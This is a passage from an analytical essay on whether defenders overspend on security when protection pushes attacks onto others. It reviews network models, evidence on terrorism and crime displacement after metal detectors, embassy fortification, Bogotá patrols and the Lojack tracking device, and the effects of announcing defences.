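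Lou and colleagues, whose model of independent targets produced heavy overspending, also simulated linked targets. They placed 64 targets in three kinds of artificial network, divided them among one to 64 defenders, and varied the chance that damage would spread along a link. They approximated the equilibria by letting defenders adjust their protection in turn from many starting points, so these results are less exact than their formulas for independent targets.

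When damage seldom spread, the defenders mostly spent too much. On a grid where damage had a one-in-ten chance of passing along each link, the best plan was no protection at all, yet 64 separate defenders ended up fully protecting every target. A few defenders, each with a block of neighbouring targets, did much better, because an attack that a defender pushed away from one target could easily land on another of its own.

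When damage spread easily, the defenders mostly spent too little. Results were worst with a middling number of defenders, and in many cases 64 defenders came close to the joint optimum. A defender with several targets gains little by moving an attack to a nearby one, because the damage is likely to spread back along the links. The most important central targets also tend to lie along the borders between defenders, and each defender leaves them to the others. Defenders with one target each care more about pushing the attack away, and their race to do so happens to provide protection that the whole network needs. A group can therefore come close to the right total because two mistakes cancel out, so this result gives little reason to trust separate decisions elsewhere.

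The same simulations gave similar results on parts of three real power networks as on the grid. Defenders overspent even when damage spread fairly easily, but only if control was divided among many defenders. At most levels of division, the outcome was close to the best one. At least in this model, power companies are therefore weaker evidence of too little protection than one might expect, given how heavily connected their systems are.

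### Why the shape of the network matters

De Witte and colleagues' model lets us find exactly where overspending on security gives way to underspending. Each agent in their network has one confidential document. Copies pass along each link with a fixed probability, so an agent may end up storing documents that belong to several others. The attacker then tries to break into one agent's system and, if he succeeds, takes everything stored there. He can see how well each agent is protected and prefers the one from whom he expects to steal the most.

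Let *n* be the number of agents and *h* the number of documents that each expects to hold, including its own. In networks where every agent has the same position, and with the cost parameters set to 1, the agents choose the following probability of stopping an attack:

((*n* − *h*)*h* + 1) / ((*n* − *h*)*h* + *n*)

The joint optimum is *h*/*n*. The table gives the results of these formulas for five agents when a copy passes along each link half the time. Each agent has two neighbours in the ring and is linked to every other agent in the complete network.

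| Network | Documents each agent holds (*h*) | Protection chosen | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2.75 | 64% | 55% |
| Complete | 4.41 | 47% | 88% |

The agents spend too much on protection in the ring network and too little in the complete network, although the attacker and the price of protection are the same in both.

The links have this effect because they reduce the value of pushing an attack away. In the ring, another agent holds a copy of your document 44% of the time on average, so if you push the attack onto somebody else, your document will probably be safe. In the complete network, the other agent has a copy 85% of the time, so you would gain very little from moving the attack. The formula includes this in the term *n* − *h*, the expected number of agents without a copy. As that number falls, agents have less reason to join a protection race.

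More links also make each agent's protection more valuable to the others. On average, a system holds 1.75 documents belonging to other agents in the ring and 3.41 in the complete network, but its owner counts only the loss of its own document.

Both effects become stronger as the network grows. In a very large ring, each agent still expects to hold only about three documents, and any one agent is very unlikely to be the victim if all are equally protected. The joint optimum therefore falls towards zero, but agents still choose about 75% because each can push the attack onto a distant agent. In a very large complete network, almost everyone has a copy of everything. The joint optimum rises towards full protection, while the protection agents choose falls towards zero.

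A ring is an extreme case, but the chance of copying matters in the same way as the number of links. De Witte and colleagues prove that in any network where all agents have the same position, the agents spend too much when copies rarely pass between them and too little when copies nearly always do. If the attack is random, however, they never spend more than the joint optimum.

Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to sabotage. The first is that the attacker always attacks somebody, so protection never deters an attack altogether, and the model may therefore exaggerate overspending. The second is that the attacker is a thief. A second copy of a document gives a thief another place to find it, but after sabotage it serves as a backup. The closest equivalent for sabotage is something that several targets need, such as a power station, a supplier or a shared network. If two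 rivals depend on the same one, neither gains much by diverting a saboteur to it, and each would like the other to pay for guarding it.

### Too much private defence and too little shared detection

Defenders can also invest too much in one kind of protection and too little in another at the same time, according to Bono (2026) in *The Adversarial Discount*, a paper on cyberattacks in which both attackers and defenders use AI. The title refers to the value that defences lose as attackers adapt to them. The more a defender invests, the more value attackers can wear down.

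His formal model has one defender with several attack surfaces, such as email, cloud services and employees' laptops. Its main result concerns the benefit of connecting warnings from different surfaces. Suppose the defender has a fixed capacity to process warnings and must divide it among *N* surfaces. Let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how much a warning on one surface helps on the others, and let *r* be the effect of an extra unit of the attacker's investment on a single surface, relative to the effect of an extra unit of the defender's. At the start of the contest, that ratio for all *N* surfaces is

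*rN* / (1 + γ(*N* − 1))

A value below 1 favours the defender. With ten surfaces and an invented *r* of 0.5, the ratio is 5 if the defender never connects its warnings, about 1.8 if γ is 0.2, and 0.5 if γ is 1. Connecting the warnings completely cancels the disadvantage of having ten surfaces to watch. (If processing capacity grows along with the number of surfaces, the defender starts from a better position.)

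Bono then considers an attacker choosing among many defenders. He picks the one with the highest expected value, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by what it would bring him. Private defence makes its buyer a less attractive target and the others relatively more attractive, so defenders buy too much of it. But some attacks can be recognised as part of a campaign only when several organisations compare what they have seen. A defender that shares its warnings through a common system helps everyone but receives only part of the benefit, so defenders share too little.

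Private defence changes the order in which an attacker ranks targets, while shared detection makes him less likely to succeed against any participant and can leave that order unchanged. As an invented example, suppose ten organisations can each contribute 3 to shared detection, and each contribution saves every organisation 1. None would contribute alone, because it would pay 3 to save 1, but if all ten contributed, each would pay 3 and save 10. Meanwhile, the same organisations may be buying private defences, such as fences, that leave the group worse off.

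Bono argues that both errors occur but does not derive them. He writes that he has not worked out the equilibrium for many defenders, and that the claim about shared detection rests on an analogy with the single-defender results and on ordinary reasoning about public goods. The size of each error is therefore unknown, and so is how one affects the other. Sandler's argument that shared intelligence can worsen a race between governments suggests that better shared detection could increase private overspending.

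Bono acknowledges another limit of shared detection. When attackers compromise a supplier, as they did with the software company SolarWinds, the breach passes to its customers automatically. Connecting the customers' warnings may reveal what the intruders do next, but it cannot stop them from getting in. The customers are in much the same position as an airline that screens its own bags but not those it accepts from other airlines.

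### State attackers who change method

Hardening is least likely to make attackers give up when they are states. Bono compares a complex attack, which crosses several of a defender's surfaces, with a simple one that uses a single surface. The complex attack is more powerful but leaves traces that the defender can connect. If the defender becomes good enough at connecting them, the attacker does better with the simple attack. Bono proves that the attacker switches at some point, but this result follows largely from his assumptions that the complex attack is the better choice when the defender connects nothing and stops being so when the defender connects a great deal.

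An attacker with little to gain might leave at that point. Bono argues that a state with a large stake in a valuable piece of infrastructure will switch to a simpler method that is harder to detect. He still counts this as a success for the defender, because the simpler attack is less powerful. But he gives no examples, and a simple attack that works can do as much damage as an elaborate one.

Hardening against such an attacker benefits other targets much less than in the example with a hundred attackers, because the attacker does not give up. The argument that breaches spread still holds, since damage passes along a link whatever the attacker's motives. If the target has no such links and the state wants to damage only that target, *D* and *S* are both close to zero, and the owner's calculation is also right for the group. The owner will still overstate the benefit of its defences if it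 counts the elaborate attacks they have stopped and some of the attackers have returned with something simpler.

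## How many attacks move: evidence from terrorism and crime

Models can show what follows if the deflection ratio *D* is larger or smaller than the protective spillover *S*, but researchers need counts of real attacks to find out which it is. They have to estimate how many attacks a target would have suffered without its protection, and how many of the attacks it avoided happened elsewhere instead. The second number is much harder to estimate, because attacks may move to another city, another method or another year. Many of the disagreements between researchers arise because some searched more widely than others for attacks that had moved.

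### Metal detectors and embassies

Airports in the United States began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and other countries soon followed. Before then, there were more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. Sandler, citing his earlier work with Enders and Cauley, reports an immediate and lasting drop of almost 11 a quarter.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational attacks (those involving people or interests of more than one country) from 1968 to 1988, sorted by method. Their model predicts the count for each kind of attack from recent counts of every kind, so it can predict a rise in one kind after a fall in another. Another variable switches on when a policy begins and measures how far the counts then depart from the prediction.

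With the detectors in place, there were 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve aircraft, such as kidnappings and sieges, and 7 more assassinations. Some other attacks also became rarer, including threats and incidents involving diplomats.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated a counterterrorism programme with even moderate rigour. They combined five studies of airport security into one estimate. According to CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, a US Justice Department summary of the review, that estimate was about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The reviewers found no statistically significant change in the total of the two.

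The table gives rough deflection ratios based on these results. The ratios assume every attack is equally harmful and exclude the kinds of attack that became rarer.

| Estimate | Fewer hijackings | More attacks of other kinds | Rough *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enders and Sandler, other hostage incidents only | 14 | 12 | 0.86 |
| Enders and Sandler, with assassinations | 14 | 19 | 1.36 |
| Lum and colleagues, all other attacks | 6.25 | 6.8 | 1.09 |

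A ratio near 1 would mean that the detectors saved airline passengers but did almost nothing for everyone else. The three figures are less independent than they seem, because four of the five studies in the review used data from 1968 to 1988 and so mostly cover the same few years around 1973.

Finding no overall effect is also only weak evidence that *D* is exactly 1. US State Department figures that Sandler reproduces show 264 transnational attacks in 1971, 558 in 1972 and 345 in 1973. Enders and Sandler's estimates for hijackings, other hostage incidents and assassinations imply a net increase of about five attacks a quarter, or 20 a year. A net increase or decrease of 20 would be hard to see among such large yearly swings.

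The value of *D* depends heavily on counting all attacks as equal. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, write that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. If so, *D* measured in deaths and injuries would be higher than in the table. But *D* measured in people taken hostage could be far below 1, because a hijacker holds a planeload of people and a kidnapper usually holds one or two.

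The people who stopped hijacking may not have been the ones who started kidnapping. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler find the switch plausible because both crimes can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity. That reasoning fits organised groups with demands, but many hijackers forced American planes to fly to Cuba, some of them to seek asylum, and kidnapping an ambassador would not have got them there. The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers, only weeks after the detectors arrived. Some of the fall in hijackings may therefore be deterrence, and some of the rise in kidnapping may have had other causes. Either would make the true *D* lower than the table's.

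The numbers for embassies are less complete. After the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. Enders and Sandler found fewer sieges in the long run but more assassinations, and Sandler says the victims were diplomats and soldiers who had left their guarded compounds. One extra assassination a quarter would cancel the gain if it did as much harm as the five attacks that stopped.

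The gains at the hardened target can also shrink over time. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after terrorists had found ways around the detectors, such as carrying plastic guns. On flights from the American East Coast, hijackers seeking asylum in Cuba threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable. When attackers return to the same target with a new method, they reduce *b*, the loss that protection prevents for its buyer, and an early evaluation would miss this.

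### After September 11

The security measures adopted after September 11, 2001, were a much larger test, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, Enders and Sandler (2005) expected attacks to move from rich countries to poor ones that could not afford as much protection. They found no such shift overall, except in attacks that killed or injured Americans. They did find a shift from Europe and Africa towards the Middle East and Asia, especially in attacks on American targets. They concluded that homeland security had made the United States safer, but not necessarily Americans abroad.

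Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, used data from 1994 to 2013 and found that attacks on American targets declined both inside and outside the United States. They concluded that tighter security at home had not pushed attacks abroad. They argue this is because most foreign groups hostile to the United States are caught up in local conflicts and attack mainly non-American targets near home. Only a handful had ever carried out operations in other countries, so closing America's borders to them disrupted few operations.

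The two results may both be right, because the studies cover different periods. Enders and Sandler's data ended in 2003, nine quarters after the attacks, while Hsu and colleagues followed events for another ten years. A shift that lasted two or three years could show up in the first study but be averaged out in the second.

Neither study isolates the effect of hardening. Hsu and colleagues represent the change by a single date, after which the United States also invaded Afghanistan and attacked al-Qaida's camps and leaders. Destroying the attackers' resources would be expected to reduce attacks everywhere, whatever the new airport checks did. The comparison would also need to include attacks on other countries' citizens, because if a group bombed Spaniards instead of Americans, Hsu and colleagues' count would show only a fall.

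The hardened target also had very few attacks from which to calculate a ratio. According to Sandler, the United States had no transnational attacks on its own soil in 1998 or 2000 and only one in 1999. Enders and Sandler similarly explain that they found no movement from rich countries to poor ones because rich countries already had few attacks and poor countries had most of them. Their method was also slightly biased against finding such movement, because countries such as Israel, Portugal and Spain joined the high-income group during the period, and their attacks were then counted in that group.

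Hsu's (2011) dissertation, *Unstoppable?*, used time series to test whether terrorists changed their weapons, targets or type of attack after each of three counterterrorism measures. In most cases they did not, and the measures still reduced attacks. This is direct evidence against a high *D*, but attackers did adapt in some cases, and a test based on a small number of attacks can easily miss a moderate change.

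After Israel built its barrier in the West Bank, attacks also seem mostly to have stopped rather than moved. Perry and colleagues found that suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths fell with little apparent displacement. In some places terrorists turned to opportunistic attacks that need less planning, as Bono predicts for an attacker who gives up elaborate methods. Attacks and deaths also fell on the Palestinian side, by considerably more than crime prevention usually reduces crime in neighbouring areas. Perry's team suggest that the barrier was used for offence as well as defence, so the result may overstate the effect of a barrier alone.

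### Counting displaced crimes

Criminologists have many more cases to work with. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarises the widest review, by Guerette and Bowers in 2009. Guerette and Bowers started from more than 200 evaluations of "situational" crime prevention, which makes crime harder by changing places and objects, for example with better locks or lighting. In 102 of these, the evaluator had examined whether crime moved or had left enough information to tell. These gave 574 observations, because one evaluator might check for a move to other streets, other hours and other types of crime.

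Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected place, in 27%. Criminologists call such a fall "diffusion of benefits", a form of protective spillover.

These percentages show how often displacement and diffusion appeared, not how much crime moved in each case, though they are often taken to mean that about a quarter of crime moves. For a rough conversion, suppose that displacement, where it appeared, moved half of the harm prevented, and that diffusion, where it appeared, prevented an extra half as much nearby. Then *D* would average 0.13 and *S* about 0.135, and a selfish buyer would make almost exactly the right choice for the group. If displacement, where it appeared, added twice as much to *D* as diffusion added to *S*, there would be some overspending. Guerette and Bowers found that displacement, where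 it happened, was on average smaller than the gain from the measure, which suggests a *D* below 1 even in the unfavourable cases, but they could make that comparison for only 13 studies.

The reviewers also looked for results "consistent with" displacement, which is a loose test because crime can rise on the next street for other reasons. The Center advises treating the figures as a general guide.

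Later reviews reached similar or more favourable conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that when policing is concentrated on small areas, displacement is "far from inevitable" and diffusion of benefits is more likely. In most of the cases they compared, crime also fell in the surrounding area, although they could not test this statistically. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviews 43 studies, none of them randomised, covering areas larger than the usual few streets. These studies also suggest that displacement is uncommon.

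Reviews can only combine what the original evaluations measured, which was mostly crime on neighbouring streets. Someone deterred by a police car may also avoid the next corner, where he can still see it, and drive to another district. A study of the neighbouring streets would record the drop in crime there but miss the crime that moved further away. Barnes's warning that many studies were too small to detect displacement also applies to most of the evaluations in these reviews. Pooling them doesn't help if they all miss the same displaced crime.

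### Doubling the patrols in Bogotá

In 2016 the new city government of Bogotá, Colombia, agreed to a test large enough to address some of these problems. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) note in *Place-based interventions at scale* that the typical earlier experiment had fewer than 30 crime "hot spots" in each group. Some evaluators had looked for spillovers only within a block or two, or only after the extra policing had ended. Bogotá had crime data for all 136,984 of its streets and recorded its patrols' locations every 30 seconds.

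The researchers and the police chose 1,919 streets with security problems, counting each stretch between two intersections as one street. They randomly assigned these streets to extra policing, better city services such as lighting and rubbish clearance, both, or neither. Police time nearly doubled on 756 streets, from 92 minutes a day to 169, and 201 streets were chosen for better services. The programme lasted eight months and added no officers. Each patrol covered about 130 streets, so nearly doubling its time on two of them took little from the rest.

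Crime may move from a treated street to a nearby control street, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. Blattman and colleagues therefore grouped the untreated streets by whether the nearest treated street was within 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres away, or farther. They first compared these groups to see whether crime had moved, then measured the programme's direct effect against streets far enough away to be unaffected.

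The best estimate is that the programme prevented only about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets in eight months. The estimate for the whole city is a rise of about 800 reported crimes, or 2%. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that about 900 extra crimes occurred elsewhere for the 100 prevented, a *D* of 9. The 900 cannot all be moved crimes, since one avoided theft does not become nine. The ratio is so high because its denominator is small and both numbers are uncertain. The data are compatible with no change in total crime (*D* = 1), or even a fall of up to 2% or 3%, but not with the larger fall the programme was meant to achieve.

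A smaller study could easily have missed displacement. Almost 78,000 streets outside the experiment lay within 250 metres of an experimental one. If all 900 extra crimes had fallen on them, that would be about one extra crime per 86 streets over eight months. An evaluator watching 100 neighbouring streets would have seen about one extra crime, too few to identify as displacement.

The type of crime mattered more than the total number. Blattman and colleagues estimate that reported property crimes rose by 990 across the city and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is. The researchers suggest that a thief deterred from one street still wants money, whereas a fight prevented tonight may never happen. If the average violent crime does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as the average property crime, the estimates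 imply that the programme reduced total harm even though it increased the number of crimes. Violent crime could well be that much more harmful, since the fall includes about 60 homicides and sexual assaults. But the evidence is suggestive at best, and the fall in homicide and rape is reported as 5% in the paper's abstract but 1% in its introduction.

Blattman, Green and colleagues became more cautious in their conclusions. The first version of their paper, *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (2017), stated that spillovers outweighed the direct effects. In the published version (2021), they say only that they found no meaningful reduction in crime, and that their estimates suggest modest direct effects with some crime displaced nearby.

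Other studies fit the idea that a lasting motive makes crime move. Drug traffickers in Mexico shifted to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in India took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. But round-the-clock police in parts of London and Buenos Aires did not visibly displace crime to neighbouring areas. The reassuring averages from the crime reviews mix planned crimes with impulsive ones. Someone who plans sabotage for months is more like a trafficker than someone who commits a crime on impulse, which is a reason to be careful with those averages.

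### Who receives the moved attacks

Even when *D* is low, a particular group can suffer a large loss. In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, Brandt and Sandler (2010) sorted victims into officials, the military, businesses and private parties, and used a statistical model to find dates when the pattern of attacks changed. As authorities became better at stopping attacks on officials and soldiers, terrorists turned to businesses and private people, who eventually became the preferred targets. Hardening does not explain all of the change, because terrorists also wanted more casualties. Sandler mentions a similar shift in which business people hire bodyguards and terrorists choose tourists instead.

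A government that counts only attacks on its own buildings will underestimate *D*, perhaps badly, because it misses attacks on everyone except the staff its security was meant to protect.

Crime in Argentina rose steeply in the late 1990s. *Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave* (2010), by Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, compares how this affected richer and poorer households. The increase in the share of people who became victims was almost 50% larger among the poor than among the rich. The gap was clear for home robberies, which richer households could resist by paying for private security. For street robberies, where money buys much less protection, the increases were similar for both groups.

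Street robbery serves as a check. If poor households had suffered more only because crime was growing faster where they lived or because police were neglecting them, we would expect a gap in street robbery too. The pattern therefore fits the prediction of Decreuse and colleagues that private protection in rich neighbourhoods sends criminals to poorer ones. But the study compares increases and does not follow burglars from one house to the next. Protection may have spared the rich a rise that would have reached the poor anyway, in which case *D* would be zero and the gap would look the same. The results show that losses became more unequal, but not how much of the inequality came from displacement.

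### Attacks that nobody counts

Nearly all of these studies miss some kinds of movement. The terrorism counts by Enders and Sandler come from ITERATE, a database built from news reports that covers only transnational attacks. If stricter borders lead a group to attack its own government instead of a foreign one, ITERATE does not record the attack. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, using a different database, calculate that there were just over three domestic attacks for each transnational one between 1970 and 2000, and more than twelve between 2005 and 2020. They note that domestic terrorism rose markedly as rich countries tightened their borders. Civil wars and insurgencies are likely to explain much of the increase, but if even a small part of it was deflected from transnational targets, *D* would change considerably, because domestic attacks are so much more numerous.

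ITERATE also leaves out insurgencies and attacks on occupying forces. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it therefore included kidnappings of foreign workers but not roadside bombs against coalition troops. This means it can't show whether attackers switched from targets in America to American soldiers in Iraq.

Attacks can also move within a site. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) describes the attack that year on Istanbul's main airport, where passengers had to pass through metal detectors to enter the terminal. Turkish officials said the attackers were turned away at the security check and came back with long-range weapons. A record of attacks by airport would show one attack at a protected airport, but not that the checkpoint had changed how it happened.

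Attacks can also move in time, which makes displacement harder to measure. Sandler argues that terrorists may bring forward attacks planned for later, as they appear to have done after the American air raid on Libya in 1986. Attacks on American and British targets jumped for about three months and returned to their old level within a year. A temporary lull after such a burst can look like success. Hardening could instead delay attacks while attackers study the new defences, and researchers who stop counting too early will mistake these delayed attacks for prevented ones.

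These omissions mostly hide moved attacks, so they bias *D* downwards. But estimates of *D* can be too high when researchers attribute a general rise in attacks to hardening, as may have happened with kidnapping in the 1970s.

### Do defenders overspend?

Whether defenders spend too much also depends on the price of protection, and there is little direct evidence on spending. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites an estimate by Sandler, Arce and Enders that the surge in counterterrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 brought only five to eight cents of benefit per dollar. The same economists estimated that homeland security spending worldwide had grown by $65 billion to $200 billion a year since 2001.

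If those figures are roughly right, the spending was far above the joint optimum, but they do not show that a race between defenders caused the excess. For a buyer to break even while the group gets back only eight cents on the dollar, the other 92 cents of benefit would have to reappear as harm elsewhere, so *D* would have to be at least 0.92 if *S* is zero. If the group gets back five cents, *D* would have to be at least 0.95. Some estimates for metal detectors are that high, but few of the crime studies come close. Most of the waste was therefore probably spending that did not pay even for the country that bought it.

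Sandler suggests a more ordinary cause, which is that voters wanted to see the government in control. President Bush proposed $37.7 billion for homeland security in 2003, almost twice the previous year's amount, at a time when about 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Sandler thinks some of this money would have saved more lives if spent on safer highways, but he adds that feeling safer has real value to a frightened public. A calculation that leaves out this value will understate the benefit of the spending. It will also understate the benefit if the spending prevented a second attack on the scale of September 11, and nobody can observe whether it did.

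Laboratory experiments remove that uncertainty. Mathews and Lowenberg cite work by Cadigan and Schmitt, who found that people overinvest in protection when it harms the other participants. This supports the behavioural part of the theory, since the participants could have noticed the trap and spent less. But the experimenters decide how much harm each purchase does to the others, so in effect they set *D* themselves, and their results cannot show its value outside the laboratory. Car-theft studies offer a better chance of measuring it, because some owners fit visible devices and others fit hidden ones.

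## Whether the attacker can see the protection

A thief who sees a steering lock on one parked car can take the next one, but he can't avoid protection he doesn't know about. If some cars carry a hidden device that could get him arrested, every car becomes riskier for him to steal, including those without one. Hidden protection therefore raises the protective spillover *S* rather than the deflection ratio *D*.

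### Why hidden protection helps the neighbours

In Shavell's example, a hidden safe doesn't divert thieves to other houses, because thieves can't tell which houses have one. But if many houses have one, burglary pays less and some thieves give it up. Owners buy too little of this protection because buying a safe doesn't make thieves less likely to choose the buyer's own house.

Hotte and van Ypersele conclude that observable protection always harms others. A visible alarm presumably persuades some burglars to give up, but those burglars would otherwise have robbed the house with the alarm, so this doesn't help the neighbours. The alarm affects the neighbours only by sending other burglars to them.

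Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, wrote out the thief's decision. A "chop shop", which takes stolen cars apart and sells the pieces, pays the thief *B* for a car. He fails with probability *P* and then goes to prison, which is as bad for him as losing *J*. Finding and taking the car costs him *C* whether he succeeds or not. He steals it if

*B*(1 − *P*) − *J* × *P* ≥ *C*

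In an invented example, *B* is 1,000, *J* is 20,000, and one car in fifty has a tracking device. A thief always fails with those cars and always succeeds with the rest. If the devices are hidden, *P* is 2% for every car, and the thief's expected payoff before his costs falls from 1,000 to 580. Thieves whose costs lie between those amounts give up. If a warning sticker marks each car that has a device, a thief can avoid those cars and still expect 1,000 from any other.

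The sticker makes the buyer's car almost safe from theft. If the protection is hidden, a thief is as likely to take her car as any other, and she gains only a better chance of getting it back. Owners therefore have the most reason to buy visible protection, which does the least for everyone else.

### A hidden device in American cities

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in one of many possible places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. It first went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) used its spread to measure how hidden protection affects people who don't buy it.

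A study of Lojack compared 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, controlling for differences in policing, local economies and the age of the population. Only about 2% of cars in a city had the device five years after it arrived, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides on the study.

After Lojack was introduced, car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, while other crimes hardly changed. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may account for part of each fall. The underlying study estimates that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year.

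That estimate allows a rough check on the size of the effect. The Notre Dame slides give the cities with Lojack an average of 1.4 million residents and 1.8 thefts per 100 residents, or about 25,000 thefts a year. If there was one car for every two residents, 2% coverage meant 14,000 devices, which would have prevented about 4,700 thefts, or a little under a fifth. But Gonzalez-Navarro cites a 60% reduction at 2% coverage from the same study. Ayres and Levitt found that the first devices in a city did much more good than later ones, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile, so the size of the effect is much less clear than its direction.

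Even a fall of a fifth seems large when 98% of cars had no device, but professional thieves handle so many cars that they are likely to take one that does. If 3% of cars are fitted, a chop shop that takes 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with a transmitter (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). With 100 cars, the chance is 95%. The signal then leads the police to the shop as well as the car. Lojack helped police break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone, and those shops could no longer buy stolen cars, whether or not the cars had the device.

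Buyers received little of this benefit, although police recovered 95% of stolen cars with the device, against about 60% of stolen cars overall, and the average loss from a theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. Ayres and Levitt estimate that owners and their insurers together captured less than a tenth of the total benefit, so *S* was more than 9. In high-crime areas, one more device brought society up to 15 times what it cost, but insurers' discounts were far too small to make owners buy as many as would have been worthwhile for society.

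These calculations assume that a fitted car is as likely to be stolen as any other. Ayres (2007), in *Freakonomics of Car Theft*, later guessed that fitted cars are stolen less often, because some "thefts" are frauds by owners who want the insurance money. He mentions an owner whose cousin took the car for him, and the device led the police to the cousin's house. If such fraud is common, insurers gain more from the device than the study assumed. But less fraud could not explain the fall in thefts across a whole city, because with 2% of cars fitted, total thefts would fall by only about 2% even if nobody stole a fitted car.

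### The same device on cars that thieves could recognise

In Mexico, Ford made an exclusive agreement to install Lojack in some new models, free to the buyer, in four states that include Mexico City and Guadalajara. The cars had no stickers, but Ford's dealers heavily advertised which models carried the device, so a thief only had to recognise the model. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study how thefts of those cars and of all others changed.

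Thefts that move from one state to another could distort a comparison between states, as they could between streets in Bogotá, so he compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for trends in each state. A second method, which used only the most distant states for comparison, gave similar results. The records include cars that the police later recovered, so a fall means thieves took fewer cars, not just that owners got more back.

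| Group of cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Ford models in the four states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the fitted cars fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models rose by 52% in states without the programme, and the risk rose by 156% in the nearest states, within about 320 kilometres. The 22 extra thefts are 18% of the 119 prevented. If the moved thefts did the same harm as the prevented ones, *D* was about 0.18, and the group kept more than four-fifths of what the owners of fitted cars gained. The extra thefts fell on owners in neighbouring states, who had bought the same cars at the same price.

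Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift in thefts to other models, probably because chop shops wanted parts for particular cars. A thief with an order for Ford parts can't fill it by stealing a Nissan, but he can steal a Ford in the next state. So *D* was low partly because the thieves had few good substitutes.

The figure of 0.18 leaves out thefts of other models, however, and the estimate for those is too uncertain to show whether thefts moved to them. Thefts of other models were so common in the four states that 119 more would have been a rise of only 3%. A rise of about 170 is within two standard errors of the estimate, so all the prevented thefts could have moved to other models without the study detecting it. The best estimate is a fall of 298, which might mean that the device closed chop shops that handled every kind of car. Gonzalez-Navarro also checked whether thieves had turned to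 models similar to the fitted ones, and found no sign of it.

The 2008 version of the study, which used a different statistical model and a somewhat longer run of data, estimated a 55% fall in thefts of fitted cars and concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighbouring states. The same researcher's revision lowered that share from over a half to under a fifth, so the exact figure should not carry much weight.

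The fitted cars also provide a small test of hidden protection. Ford paid for the tracking service for one year, after which owners had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% did. Nobody could tell from the outside who had stopped paying. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and still 44% lower in the second, so owners who let the service lapse seem to have kept most of its protection without paying. Thieves may not have known that the service could lapse, which would produce the same result.

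Ford ended the programme in 2006 to cut costs, because it had not raised the models' market share. Buyers apparently gave little weight to a device that halved their risk of theft, so owners don't always join a protection race even when they would benefit. The company that ran Lojack in Mexico then offered it to any owner. Gonzalez-Navarro expects this to have made all cars safer, as in the United States, but his data end too early to test it.

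### Announcing defences at a few large sites

Bier, working with Oliveros and Samuelson, studied a defender with a few valuable sites who doesn't know which one an attacker most wants to hit. The attacker chooses the site where the value he places on it, multiplied by his chance of success, is highest. Bier concludes that a single defender should generally make her defences public. She could announce the plan she would have chosen in secret, so she loses nothing by going public, and she may find a better plan that steers the attacker towards a site where he does less damage.

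Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 100 from a successful attack on its large site and 20 from one on its small site. The attacker wants publicity and values success at 50 for the large site and 45 for the small one. Attacks on either site succeed 90% of the time, so the expected value to him is 45 for the large site and 40.5 for the small one, and he attacks the large site. The company then hardens the large site until attacks on it succeed only half the time. If it does this secretly, he still attacks the large site, and the company's expected loss is 50. If it announces the change, attacking the large site is worth 25 to him, so he attacks the small one, and the company's expected loss is 18.

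Now suppose the second site belongs to a competitor, which would also lose 100. The announcement reduces the first company's expected loss from 50 to 0 and raises the competitor's from 0 to 90. Their combined expected loss is 40 higher than if the first company had kept quiet. Publicity that helps an owner protect its own sites can therefore harm separate owners as a group, and none of them has a reason to keep quiet for the others' sake.

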